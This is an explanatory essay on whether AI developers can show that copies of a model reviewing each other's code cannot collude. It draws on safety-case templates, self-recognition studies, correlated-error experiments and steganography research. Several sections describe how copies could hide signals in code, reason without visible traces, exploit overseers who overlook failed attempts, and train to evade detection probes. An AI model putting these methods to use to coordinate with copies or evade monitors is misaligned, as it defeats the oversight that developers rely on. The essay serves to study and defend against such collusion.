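# What Evidence Could Support a Safety-Case Claim That AI Copies Cannot Collude

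## What does it mean to claim that AI copies cannot collude?

AI companies increasingly use AI models to check the work of other AI models, and the checker is often a second copy of the model that did the work. A copy is a separate running instance with the same weights (the numbers set during training) but its own context, meaning the instructions, files and conversation it is given. Copies may review software that another copy wrote, grade answers during training, or monitor other copies for misbehaviour. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes all of these uses. At Anthropic, a person must review each code change before it enters a shared codebase, and Claude also reviews the change but cannot block it.

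A developer might have a model review its own code for mostly practical reasons. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that an AI system may take so many actions that having trusted people review them all would be too expensive. A weaker model could replace those people cheaply, but it may miss flaws that a stronger model could catch. The best available reviewer is therefore the developer's best model, which probably also wrote the code.

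Collusion means two or more copies acting together, against their instructions, to hide something from the people overseeing them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, count it as a weakness of several safety methods in which AI systems judge or oppose each other, including training on AI feedback and debates between two models before a human judge. In their example, ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent. If the safeguards always fail together, they all fail one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Suppose one copy writes a harmful change in 1 task out of 100, and the reviewing copy passes 1 harmful change out of 100. If the failures are independent, harmful code reaches the product in 1 task out of 10,000. The rate rises to 1 in 100 if the reviewing copy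 passes exactly the changes that the writing copy deliberately inserted.

Copies can also fail together without colluding, because they had the same training and so share blind spots. If one copy does not understand a flaw, the other will probably miss it too. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests training the reviewing models on different data to reduce such shared mistakes, and notes that developers can measure whether this works. Collusion is harder to measure, because models that deliberately wait for a good moment to misbehave together may show no rise in error rate beforehand.

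### From a test result to a safety claim

Suppose a developer uses one copy of its model, the author copy, to write code changes. Another copy, the reviewer copy, reads each change and either passes it or flags it for a person. The developer wants to claim that the reviewer copy knowingly passes a harmful change less than once in 1,000 opportunities.

Such a claim is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which everyone assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. Those reasons have to concern outcomes, so reporting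 that the testing followed best practice isn't enough.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose the reviewer copy flagged all 5,000 harmful changes that testers planted. That result is evidence, but the claim is about real work, so the argument has to show that the planted changes resemble the ones a misbehaving author copy would write, and that the reviewer copy acted in the test as it would on the job. The template calls this step substitution, because a statement about a test takes the place of a statement about the world. It attaches the assumption behind this step as a separate side-claim, which also needs support, and lists "defeaters", ways the evidence could fail to support the claim.

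Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, object that this same template at one point puts evidence directly under a claim, with no argument connecting them. This matters for collusion because few people will dispute the count of flagged changes, but most could dispute what it implies. They also argue, more broadly, that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the safety case. A developer who takes this seriously would want to show how its training and system design make collusion difficult, as well as how the finished copies performed.

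### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe into four kinds, and explain them by analogy with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond.

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm, whatever its aims.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The system could do harm if left alone, but restrictions such as monitoring or isolation prevent it.
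- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The system could do harm and reliably behaves well anyway.
- **Deference:** the head of the security firm says that the diamond is secure. A credible AI adviser vouches for the system.

They expect developers to move down this list as models improve, because a model that can do half of the economy's mental work will probably also have some dangerous abilities.

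The claim that copies cannot collude does not fit neatly into one category of safety argument. A developer who uses one copy to review another's work is making a control argument, because the review restricts the author copy. Clymer and colleagues consider a similar arrangement, in which a "watchdog" model monitors an agent. They assume the worst of the agent and assume that the watchdog is reliable, and they say the second assumption needs a separate trustworthiness argument. If both models are copies, the developer distrusts a set of weights when they write code but trusts the same weights when they review it. This is not quite a contradiction, since a model may behave badly in one context and well in another, but the developer has to argue that this model does. Claiming that the copies cannot collude is an attempt to avoid this problem, because if the claim is true, the developer can distrust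 both copies and still rely on the review.

### How an inability argument runs

The argument begins with a red team, a group of people or models assigned to make a system fail so that its weaknesses are found before deployment. The main steps in Clymer and colleagues' version are as follows.

1. The red team lists the strategies by which the system could cause the harm. For the two copies, the list would include the author copy signalling to the reviewer copy, and the two settling on the same plan without any signal.
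2. For each strategy the red team designs a proxy task, a safe stand-in. A model that fails the proxy task should be unable to carry out the real strategy. Here the task might be to get harmless but forbidden changes through review while a person reads everything that both copies write.
3. The developer brings out the best performance it can from the model on these tasks. This is elicitation, and it covers prompting, building tools for the model and training it on the task itself.
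4. The model still fails.

The model must also stay unable to collude for as long as it is in use, including after any modification. The red team must be good enough at finding strategies, compared with the system it is testing and with the people who might misuse that system. Clymer and colleagues think this second condition could be hard to justify, because no red team will find every strategy.

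A claim that copies cannot collude depends heavily on elicitation. One success proves that an ability exists, but a failure is evidence of inability only if the model was really trying and had the right help. The precautions in Anthropic's 2024 safety-case sketches include reading transcripts of failed attempts to see whether the model attempted the task at all, and training the model on the test wherever the test allows it. Clymer and colleagues called training on human demonstrations the "gold standard" for inability arguments, but conceded that the conditions under which it works are poorly understood. One gap they name is that a model might succeed by a strategy that the demonstrations do not contain. This gap looks especially serious for collusion because no human demonstrator has ever had to coordinate with an exact duplicate of himself, so the training examples may not show whatever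 advantage copies get from sharing weights.

A developer can compensate for a gap in elicitation by showing a margin of safety, meaning that the model also fails at much easier versions of the task. The red team could let the two copies agree on a plan in advance, or give them many attempts. If trained copies fail even then, a gap in elicitation matters less. If they succeed at the easy version and fail at the realistic one, the safety case depends on how much harder the realistic version is.

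### Cannot, would not, would be caught

People who call a reviewer copy safe may mean that it cannot collude with the author copy, that it would not, or that the overseers would catch it. Balesni and colleagues give a formula that keeps these apart. They write about scheming, by which they mean an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing aims that its developers did not intend:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it will)

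If we replace scheming with collusion, "cannot" concerns the first factor and "would not" the second. "Would be caught" concerns the third, because a plot that the overseers discover in time does no harm. The product is close to zero if any one factor is, but each factor needs its own evidence.

To support "cannot", the developer tries as hard as possible to make the copies collude and reports that the copies failed. This claim is attractive because it does not depend on what the copies want, and Balesni and colleagues regard the science behind arguments about what a model will want as too immature to support a safety case. But a single pair of copies that colludes successfully under training would refute the claim. Anthropic makes a weaker claim about Claude Opus 4.6, calling collusion "unlikely".

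Evidence that copies would not collude comes from leaving them alone with an opportunity to do so. The typical tool is a honeypot, a planted test that looks like a real opportunity to misbehave. For example, *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether competing agents accept an offer to collude. Agents refused when the wording of the offer gave them an ethical cue, but the paper treats those refusals as weak reassurance because someone proposing a conspiracy has no reason to include such a cue. Even if a model refused every honeypot without a cue, it might still be able to collude.

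The claim that collusion "would be caught" is about the overseers and their tools. Testing it requires having a red team stage cases of collusion and counting how many the overseers find. Clean logs from ordinary work are poor evidence, since they look the same whether nothing happened or nobody noticed. The overseers also have to be someone other than the copies, because if only another copy of the same model could catch the reviewer copy, the developer would already be assuming that copies don't collude.

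Multiplying a one-in-ten probability for each of the three factors gives one in 1,000, the same number as in the developer's claim, but the claim is about how often the copies collude. A one-in-ten chance that the copies can collude expresses the developer's doubt about this model. If they can, they may collude at every opportunity, a rate far above one in 1,000. Balesni and colleagues expect any figures that developers put into the formula today to be badly calibrated, and offer the formula as a way to organise the reasoning.

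Sam Bowman of Anthropic spent six months with colleagues on a pilot safety assessment of Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reported that the usual division of safety arguments into capability, alignment and control was inadequate for today's models. A developer may well need some of each kind of argument, but it still has to know which claim a given test supports, because copies that decline many honeypots may still be able to collude.

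### Making the claim testable

The claim "the copies cannot collude" is too vague to test. The developer's version includes a number, but it is still not specific enough for two people to agree on whether an experiment had refuted it.

| What to specify | In the code-review example | Why the result depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights, with the instructions and tools each copy has | A newer model, or the same one with better tools, may succeed where this one failed |
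| Task | Review of changes to a named codebase, with a written definition of "harmful" | Harm may be easier to hide in some kinds of code than in others |
| Channels between copies | Everything the author copy can write that the reviewer copy will read: the code, its comments, any shared notes or memory | Each additional channel is another way to coordinate |
| Stakes | What a harmful change could do once it is in the product | A model may behave well over trifles and badly when much depends on the outcome |
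| Error rate | Below 1 in 1,000 opportunities, at a stated level of confidence | Without a threshold, no number of failures would refute the claim |

Not every risk assessment commits to a threshold. Anthropic staff explained that they called their 2025 pilot document a "risk report" because they were not arguing that the risk had reached a level fixed in advance. In a sketch of what a full safety case might contain, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The one-in-1,000 threshold is far looser, which can be acceptable because it covers only one step. The final risk also depends on how often the author copy writes harmful changes and on what other checks back up the reviewer copy.

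An "opportunity" here is one harmful change by the author copy that reaches the reviewer copy. Harmless changes don't count, because including them would make almost any reviewer look good. An average over opportunities can still mislead. Suppose harmful changes to the company's own monitoring software make up 1 in 2,000 of the test set, and the reviewer copy passes all of them but flags everything else. The claim is then true, but the review is worthless where a colluding pair would most want it to be. The developer therefore needs a separate rate for the high-stakes cases.

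The word "knowingly" also makes the claim hard to test. It excludes honest oversights, but a log records only that the reviewer copy passed a change, not whether it noticed the flaw. A developer can show the same change to a fresh copy and ask directly about the flaw. If that copy finds it easily, the original pass looks suspicious, though carelessness could also explain it. Alternatively, the developer can count every harmful change the reviewer passes, which gives an upper bound on the number it passed knowingly. However, few reviewers of any kind are likely to miss fewer than one harmful change in 1,000.

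Any reviewer copy can pass a harmful change, because it only has to answer "pass". Any inability to collude must therefore lie in another part of the task, such as recognising that the author copy wants this change through, or passing it without leaving anything for the overseers to notice.

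## What would copies need to be able to do in order to collude?

Suppose the author copy is trying to get a harmful change into the product and needs the reviewer copy to let it through. The most demanding version of this plot requires six abilities.

1. Notice that the opportunity is real. If the situation is a planted test, going ahead gives the plot away.
2. Recognise that a copy is on the other side. A person or a different model would probably report the flaw.
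3. Settle on the same plan. The copies must agree on which flaws to let through, perhaps without ever exchanging a message.
4. Pass whatever information the plan needs. The author copy may have to tell the reviewer copy that a flaw is deliberate, in a form that people reading along do not notice.
5. Reason about the plot without leaving a visible trace. Many models write out their working before they answer, and overseers can read it.
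6. Act reliably. Both copies have to do their part at the right moment, and often enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

Few plots need all six. The table compares three routes by which a harmful change could get through review.

| Ability | Author copy sends a hidden signal | Both copies follow the same unspoken rule | Reviewer copy passes any flaw it expects people to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a real opportunity | Helps | Helps | Helps |
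| Recognise a copy | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Settle on the same plan | Needed, including what the signal means | Needed | Not needed |
| Pass information | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Reason without a visible trace | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Act reliably | Both copies | Both copies | Reviewer copy only |

The cases in the right-hand column barely count as collusion, since the copies do not act together. They would still refute the developer's claim about how rarely the reviewer copy knowingly passes a harmful change.

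A route to collusion fails if the copies lack any one of the abilities it requires. For example, copies that cannot pass hidden messages cannot collude by signalling. But they might still collude by one of the other two routes, and the safety case has to block every route, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

Being able to recognize a real opportunity would help a copy collude, but it isn't necessary. Balesni and colleagues point out that a system could act on, say, one opportunity in 10,000. It would then probably get through testing without acting and still act at some point in deployment, which lasts much longer.

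Reasoning without a visible trace looks like the best ability to rule out, since all three routes need it. Balesni and colleagues distinguish three levels of reasoning about a plot. Visible reasoning appears in the model's output, where a person or a monitoring system can easily spot it. Obfuscated reasoning appears there too, but in a form that a monitor could miss. Hidden reasoning produces no visible intermediate output, for instance because it happens entirely inside the network. A model limited to visible reasoning could not carry out any of these plots unnoticed if someone reads its output. Inventing a code probably takes many steps of hidden reasoning, whereas deciding to say "pass" may take very few.

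### From abilities to proxy tasks

Balesni and colleagues describe a four-step procedure for testing capabilities. First, evaluators draw a graph in which each node is an ability and each arrow shows how one ability affects another. Second, they design tasks for the nodes. Third, they run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task. Fourth, they combine these probabilities into a probability that the model has the ability they are worried about. In practice, evaluators usually leave out the graph and the explicit probabilities.

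Goemans and colleagues, whose safety-case template concerns cyberattacks, start from scenarios that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. They recommend covering at least the easiest scenarios, because a system that fails those is unlikely to manage harder ones. An easy scenario for code review might tell each copy that the other is a copy, give them a shared notes file, and ask them to get a harmless but forbidden change past a person who is only skimming. The developer could also test abilities separately. To test recognition, it could show the model several code changes and ask which ones it wrote. To test planning, it could ask two isolated copies to each pick a change from the same list, then count how often their picks match.

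Among other errors in this translation, the graph may leave out an ability or a whole route, and Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed procedure for ensuring that it is complete. Goemans and colleagues face the same problem with new kinds of cyberattack. They propose watching for such attacks after release and keeping an emergency plan for taking the system offline. This would work less well against collusion, because the people watching would not notice a successful plot.

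The task may also measure something other than the intended ability. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a large test of what models know about themselves and their surroundings, includes a self-recognition task. The model is given a passage written by a person and a continuation, and has to pick the one it is more likely to have written. A model could do well just by telling AI writing from human writing, but the reviewer copy would need to tell its own writing from that of another AI.

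Testing abilities separately can also miss how they combine, which Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater. Two copies might fail to agree on a plan from scratch but succeed when they have a shared file to start from. Developers should therefore test whole plots as well as their parts. Goemans and colleagues also worry that evaluators under commercial pressure will pick tasks the model happens to do badly on, and suggest having outsiders check the choice.

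Even a well-chosen task needs a pass mark. In the cyber template, evaluators ask whether the AI lets a non-expert perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, which they can estimate by testing people. Nobody has a comparable standard for how well an AI cooperates with its own copies.

### Do models recognise their own work?

Researchers can test recognition more directly than the other abilities on this list, but the results conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the earlier work. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to tell their own outputs from those of people and other models, and became very good at it after further training. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent ability. The models they tested chose whichever answer they rated best instead of identifying their own.

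In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) report the clearest negative result. They collected 1,000 texts of about 100 words, 100 from each of ten models, and another 1,000 of about 500 words. When they asked each model to name the author from a list of the ten, accuracy was 10.3% on one set and 10.9% on the other, compared with 10% for guessing. They also asked each model whether it had written the text. Average accuracy was 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones, but a model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%.

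Some of these failures had little to do with recognising a style. In one case GPT-5 leaned towards "no", reasoning that it was unwise to claim authorship without certainty. In another it ruled out GPT-5 as the author, reasoning that GPT-5 had not been released yet. A colluding copy would not share the reluctance to claim authorship, and one sentence in its instructions could correct the mistake about the release.

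Models may also recognise their own text without reporting it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word. In models trained to act as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower on their own text. Each of five models from different developers was most confident when reading its own text. For Llama-3.1-70B, this held even when the text appeared in the user's part of the conversation, which is roughly how a reviewer copy would see another copy's work. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size up to 70 billion.

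When asked, Llama-3.1-70B could also say that someone else had written the start of its answer, but this relied on a different internal mechanism. A test that only asks "did you write this?" could therefore miss implicit recognition. It isn't clear that a model could use implicit recognition to decide whether to approve a code change, and the models tested were much less capable than frontier models.

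By contrast, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that four open models detected edits to their written reasoning only slightly more often than chance, even when warned that it might have been edited. The models did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. The study could not include the leading proprietary models because their developers do not let outsiders insert reasoning.

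I would not rest a safety case on any of the negative results.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that trained classifiers can attribute writing to its source model with high accuracy, so the text itself contains enough information to identify the model that wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues' result suggests that models can learn to use that information. A reviewer copy may not need it, because its instructions may name the author, or it may know from public reports that the company uses one model for both jobs. A guess would also usually be right at a company that uses its best model for everything.

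### Why the probabilities do not simply multiply

Suppose tests show that the copies manage each of the six abilities half the time. Multiplying the six rates gives a 1 in 64 chance (about 1.6%) that they manage all six, but this assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. If all six depend on whether the model has understood its situation, the copies may manage all six 50% of the time and none the rest of the time.

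Balesni and colleagues' formula avoids this error because each of its factors is conditional on the one before it. Separate tests do not provide these conditional probabilities. To estimate the chance that copies agree on a plan once they have recognised each other, the tester has to tell them they are copies and then see whether they agree.

The two copies' contributions are not independent either. Engineers met a similar problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. Such a system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work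 with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. If failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails),

and each term on the right follows from the programs' individual failure rates. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of shared failures at 127. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. The result was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

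The students did not need to communicate to make the same mistakes. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Programs from both universities shared faults.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested, and later defended the experiment against critics. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and got a similar result. The 48 programs, written in three languages with five agent systems, produced 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

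Reviewing is closer to judging than to programming, and AI judges share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the items in one test set, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

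The multiple gets larger as errors get rarer. For two reviewers who each miss a fraction *m* of flaws, with correlation *r* between their misses,

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m).

With *m* at 1% and *r* at 0.56, both miss about 1 flaw in 177. Independent reviewers would both miss 1 in 10,000.

None of these experiments paired an author with a reviewer, but Hossain and colleagues used copies of the same model as judges, with two different prompts. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.08 lower than between different models' errors on one dataset and 0.19 higher on another. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Sharing weights therefore does not guarantee highly correlated errors, at least when the instructions differ, as they do for an author and a reviewer.

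The experiments also concern honest mistakes, whereas a plot depends on the copies succeeding together. Copies that respond to the same cues could act on the same opportunities far more often than independent copies would. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. A developer who needs a very low rate of collusion should therefore measure how often pairs of copies succeed, rather than calculate that rate from the performance of single copies.

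### When is an attempt worth the risk?

Copies that can collude may still do it so unreliably that trying is a bad bet. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* what the model gains if it does, and *L* what the model loses if the overseers catch it. Assume for now that they catch every failed attempt, and that not trying is worth zero. The expected value of an attempt is

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

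This is positive when

p > L / (L + G).

The copies need to succeed more than 95% of the time if the loss is 19 times the gain, and more than 50% of the time if the loss and gain are equal.

By this reasoning, deterrence can require a much lower failure rate than inability does. If the loss is 19 times the gain, the developer only has to show that coordination fails more than one time in 20. But the argument now depends on what the copies would do, because *G* and *L* measure how much the model cares about each outcome, which the developer cannot observe. *p* is also the model's own estimate, so an overconfident model may try to collude even when its actual chance of success is too low to justify the risk.

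Deterrence fails when the model has little to lose. If it expects the developer to retrain or replace it soon anyway, it may lose almost nothing by getting caught. If the loss from failure is one-ninth of the gain from success, the expected gain from an attempt is positive at any success rate above 10%.

It also fails when failed attempts go unnoticed. Let *q* be the chance that the overseers recognise a failed attempt as deliberate. The expected loss from failure shrinks from *L* to *qL*, and the break-even point becomes

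p > qL / (qL + G).

When the loss is 19 times the gain, the break-even point falls from 95% to 50% if the overseers recognise only 1 failed attempt in 19, and to 16% if they recognise 1 in 100. Balesni and colleagues describe a safeguard that could have this effect. When a system's work looks suspicious, a weaker and more trusted model takes over and no person investigates, so the system could make many failed attempts without anyone knowing.

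Ordinary code review has the same weakness. When a reviewer flags a harmful change, people will usually assume it is a bug, and the author copy can fix it and try again later. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. The reviewer copy risks even less, because deliberately letting a flaw through looks the same as missing it. A developer can raise *q* by investigating every flagged change as possible sabotage, but the investigators would have to tell deliberate flaws from mistakes.

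## Can a limit on hidden messages rule out collusion?

An author copy can signal to the reviewer copy only through what passes between them. A developer might therefore try to show that the code, comments and notes leave too little room for a hidden signal.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of argument since 1973, when Butler Lampson published a short note on the confinement problem. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes the setting, in which a customer gives confidential data to a service program, which processes the data and sends a bill to the program's owner. The owner needs the bill but must not learn the data. The program can still leak some of the data by adjusting the amount of the bill, which makes the bill a covert channel, an unintended route for information. The customer can close this channel by calculating the bill herself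 and letting the owner accept or reject it. But Lampson suspected that complete confinement would often be impossible in systems of even moderate complexity. He advised designers to reduce the capacity of any channel they could not remove, as far as they could while keeping the system useful.

In Gustavus Simmons's prisoners' problem, from 1984, two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden delivers their letters but reads each one first, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. In code review, the two AI copies are the prisoners and the developer is the warden. The developer can either limit how much information their messages can carry or get better at spotting hidden messages.

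### How much can a code change carry?

Channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that can pass reliably through a channel. If a channel delivers one of *N* distinct messages without error, its capacity is log₂ *N* bits per use. Noise lowers this. If each bit has a probability *e* of arriving flipped, the capacity per bit sent is

C = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e × log₂ e − (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e).

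At *e* = 11% the capacity is half a bit. It reaches zero only at *e* = 50%, when the output has no connection to the input.

The reviewer copy's verdict, pass or flag, can carry at most one bit. This limit is unusually good evidence for a safety case because it follows from the format and holds however capable the model is. But to collude by signalling, the author copy must send information to the reviewer copy, and a code change can carry far more than one bit.

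Suppose the author copy puts a hidden mark on its harmful changes, and the reviewer copy passes any change that has the mark. A one-bit mark would appear by chance in half of all changes. If a red team wrote 5,000 harmful changes as a test, the reviewer copy would pass about 2,500 of them, and the developer would stop using it. A ten-bit mark would appear by chance in one of every 2¹⁰ = 1,024 changes. The reviewer copy would pass about five of the 5,000, which is just within the developer's limit of 1 in 1,000 and would look like ordinary mistakes.

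Ten bits is very little to hide in a 1,000-word report. The author copy could do it by making one choice between two equally good wordings in every 100 words, which leaks only 0.01 bit per word.

The developer can reduce the free choices. For example, a trusted program could strip out the comments and put the code into a standard layout, and another model could paraphrase any notes. Eliminating them all is much harder. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) traces the basic vulnerability to the many plausible ways a language model can continue a text, which leave room for a hidden message in fluent writing. To remove all that room, the developer would have to take away every choice the reviewer copy can see, and then the author copy would no longer be writing the code.

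Lowering the rate also may not keep the total leak small, because the total can be as large as the capacity of each message times the number of messages. At 0.001 bit per word, a 1,000-word report can carry one bit, and ten such reports can carry ten. If the reviewer copy sees several reports together, or keeps notes between reviews, the author copy can spread one mark across them.

The developer also has to establish the rate. An experiment can show how much a model managed to send, which is a lower limit on the capacity, but a safety case needs an upper limit. Counting the possible messages gives an upper limit, though for free text that limit is far too high to be useful.

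### When can overseers spot a hidden message?

A developer that cannot close the channel might still monitor it. Christian Cachin's 1998 model of steganography compares the probability distribution of ordinary texts, *P*, with that of texts containing hidden messages, *Q*. The difference between them is their relative entropy,

D = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible text *x*. If *D* is zero, the two distributions are identical and no test of the text can do better than guessing. If the overseers never accuse an ordinary text, they miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−D). At *D* = 0.01, that is 99.3%. But *D* adds up over independent texts. Over 1,000 such reports it reaches 10, and the overseers' minimum chance of missing the whole series falls to 1 in 1,024.

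Collecting more text therefore helps the overseers if they know what the model's ordinary writing looks like. If they use an earlier version of the model as the standard, they could miss hidden data. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* proves that a model can hide large amounts of data while its output shifts no more than it would after normal fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Developers adjust their models all the time, so a shift of that size would not look suspicious.

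Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) considered overseers with limited computing power, who may be unable to detect a hidden message even if a perfect test exists in theory. Schroeder de Witt cites their work and later results to argue that sufficiently capable agents can build channels that such overseers can't detect. The agents need suitable shared resources to coordinate, but they don't need a secret key if the text leaves enough free choice. This matters for copies of a model because their weights would make a poor secret key, since the developer has them too.

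These results assume that the overseers only read the messages. A developer can also rewrite them, or pose as one copy to see whether the other responds to a suspected signal. Schroeder de Witt expects impersonation to stop working once agents can authenticate each other's messages.

### Why a small leak can do great harm

Schroeder de Witt's main argument is that reliably limiting how much information leaks may not limit the damage. When an ordinary billing program leaks part of a customer's record, it doesn't choose the part that would do the most damage. A strategic program, one that can reason about the effects of what it sends, could pick a single damaging fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the program and its owner both see that fact as the obvious one to send, the message doesn't have to identify the fact and only has to carry the answer, which may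 take one bit.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is data compression in one sense, but he is concerned that the sender chooses what to keep based on how much harm it will do.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 calls it unlikely that the model can communicate complex plans to other copies through "high bitrate" steganography. This gives some reassurance about plots that need detailed instructions, but little about code review, where a ten-bit mark may be enough for the author copy to signal that the reviewer copy should pass a particular harmful change.

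A limit on capacity is much more useful when the harm requires a lot of data. Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, partly to protect model weights that take up several terabytes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so smuggling it out at ten bits per report would take 800 billion reports.

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would allow a developer to argue from a limited leak to limited harm:

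- The sender is not strategic.
- The communicating parties lack the shared resources to make a harmful fact stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey it.

Engineers might show that a conventional program is not a strategic sender if they specified its every step. They cannot certify a trained model this way because nobody has a complete specification of how it behaves. Inspecting the model's internal workings helps only if they can interpret what they find. Capability tests might show that a small model is too weak to work out what would be worth leaking, but this is hard to believe of a frontier model that a company trusts to write its code. The developer could offer evidence that the model is not inclined to leak anything, but that would support a claim that it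 would not collude, rather than that it cannot.

Shared resources are an even bigger problem for copies. In Schroeder de Witt's example, the program and its owner share some knowledge about the world, while two copies of a model share everything they learned in training. A developer would need experiments in which pairs of copies try hard to settle on the same fact and the same mark for it, and fail.

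An advantage of the capacity condition is that it can be quantified. If 1 in 100 code changes is deliberately harmful, the entropy of whether a given change is harmful is H(0.01), or about 0.08 bits. This is far less than ten bits because a mark takes up ten bits only in the few changes that carry it, and gives the reviewer copy less than a tenth of a bit of information per change on average. To stay below 0.08 bits in a 1,000-word report, the leak would have to be under 0.00008 bits per word, more than 100 times lower than in the earlier example. If only 1 change in 1,000 is harmful, the limit falls to about 0.01 bits for the whole report, so rare sabotage is the hardest to block this way. Even a channel below the limit could carry a signal about some of the harmful changes, and Schroeder de Witt concludes that stopping a strategic sender requires removing the channel, not just reducing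 it.

He also recommends considering which joint actions remain possible despite the controls and how bad their outcomes could be. For code review, this would mean limiting the damage a harmful change could do after the reviewer copy has approved it.

### What can models learn to hide?

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide messages in their output, then tried to detect the messages. In their scenario, a bank runs a model on its own computers without knowing that an attacker has trained it to take confidential details from its instructions and hide them in harmless-looking public text. The attacker then reads the text and extracts the details.

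The researchers used five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each secret was 32 bits long, or four typed characters. They tested each model on secrets and requests not in its training data. To look for hidden messages, they used probes, small programs trained to recover the secret from a model's internal activity. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. In a second stage, they trained the models to evade the linear probe while still sending the secrets.

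| Result across the five models | After training to hide secrets | After further training to evade the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Individual bits correct | 96.8–97.8% | 98.2–99.1% |
| Whole secret correct | 37.5–61.5% | 58.2–79.2% |
| Average change on six capability benchmarks | −0.8 to −6.4 points | −1.3 to −8.3 points |
| Models detected by the linear probe | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Models detected by the neural-network probe | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
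| Models detected by at least one probe | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A random guess would match the whole secret about once in 81 million tries. The first-stage figures understate what was possible, because the researchers deliberately stopped that training early. Each secret fitted into a passage of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), so these models sent about one bit per token, roughly 100 times the rate in the code-review example. If errors in separate bits are independent, a ten-bit mark would arrive intact 72–80% of the time with the first-stage models and 83–91% of the time with the evasive ones.

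The loss in general ability was usually small. The worst was in Ministral 8B, which dropped 19 points on a test of school mathematics. A developer might notice that, but would probably miss Phi-4 14B's average loss of 1.3 points.

The evasive models got past the neural-network probe even though the researchers had never trained them against it. This is a problem for a developer who hopes that a second, secret detector will catch what the first one misses. However, the detection rule was fairly lenient, because it flagged a model only if the probe's score was abnormal at every layer the researchers tracked. A stricter rule might have caught more models but also raised more false alarms.

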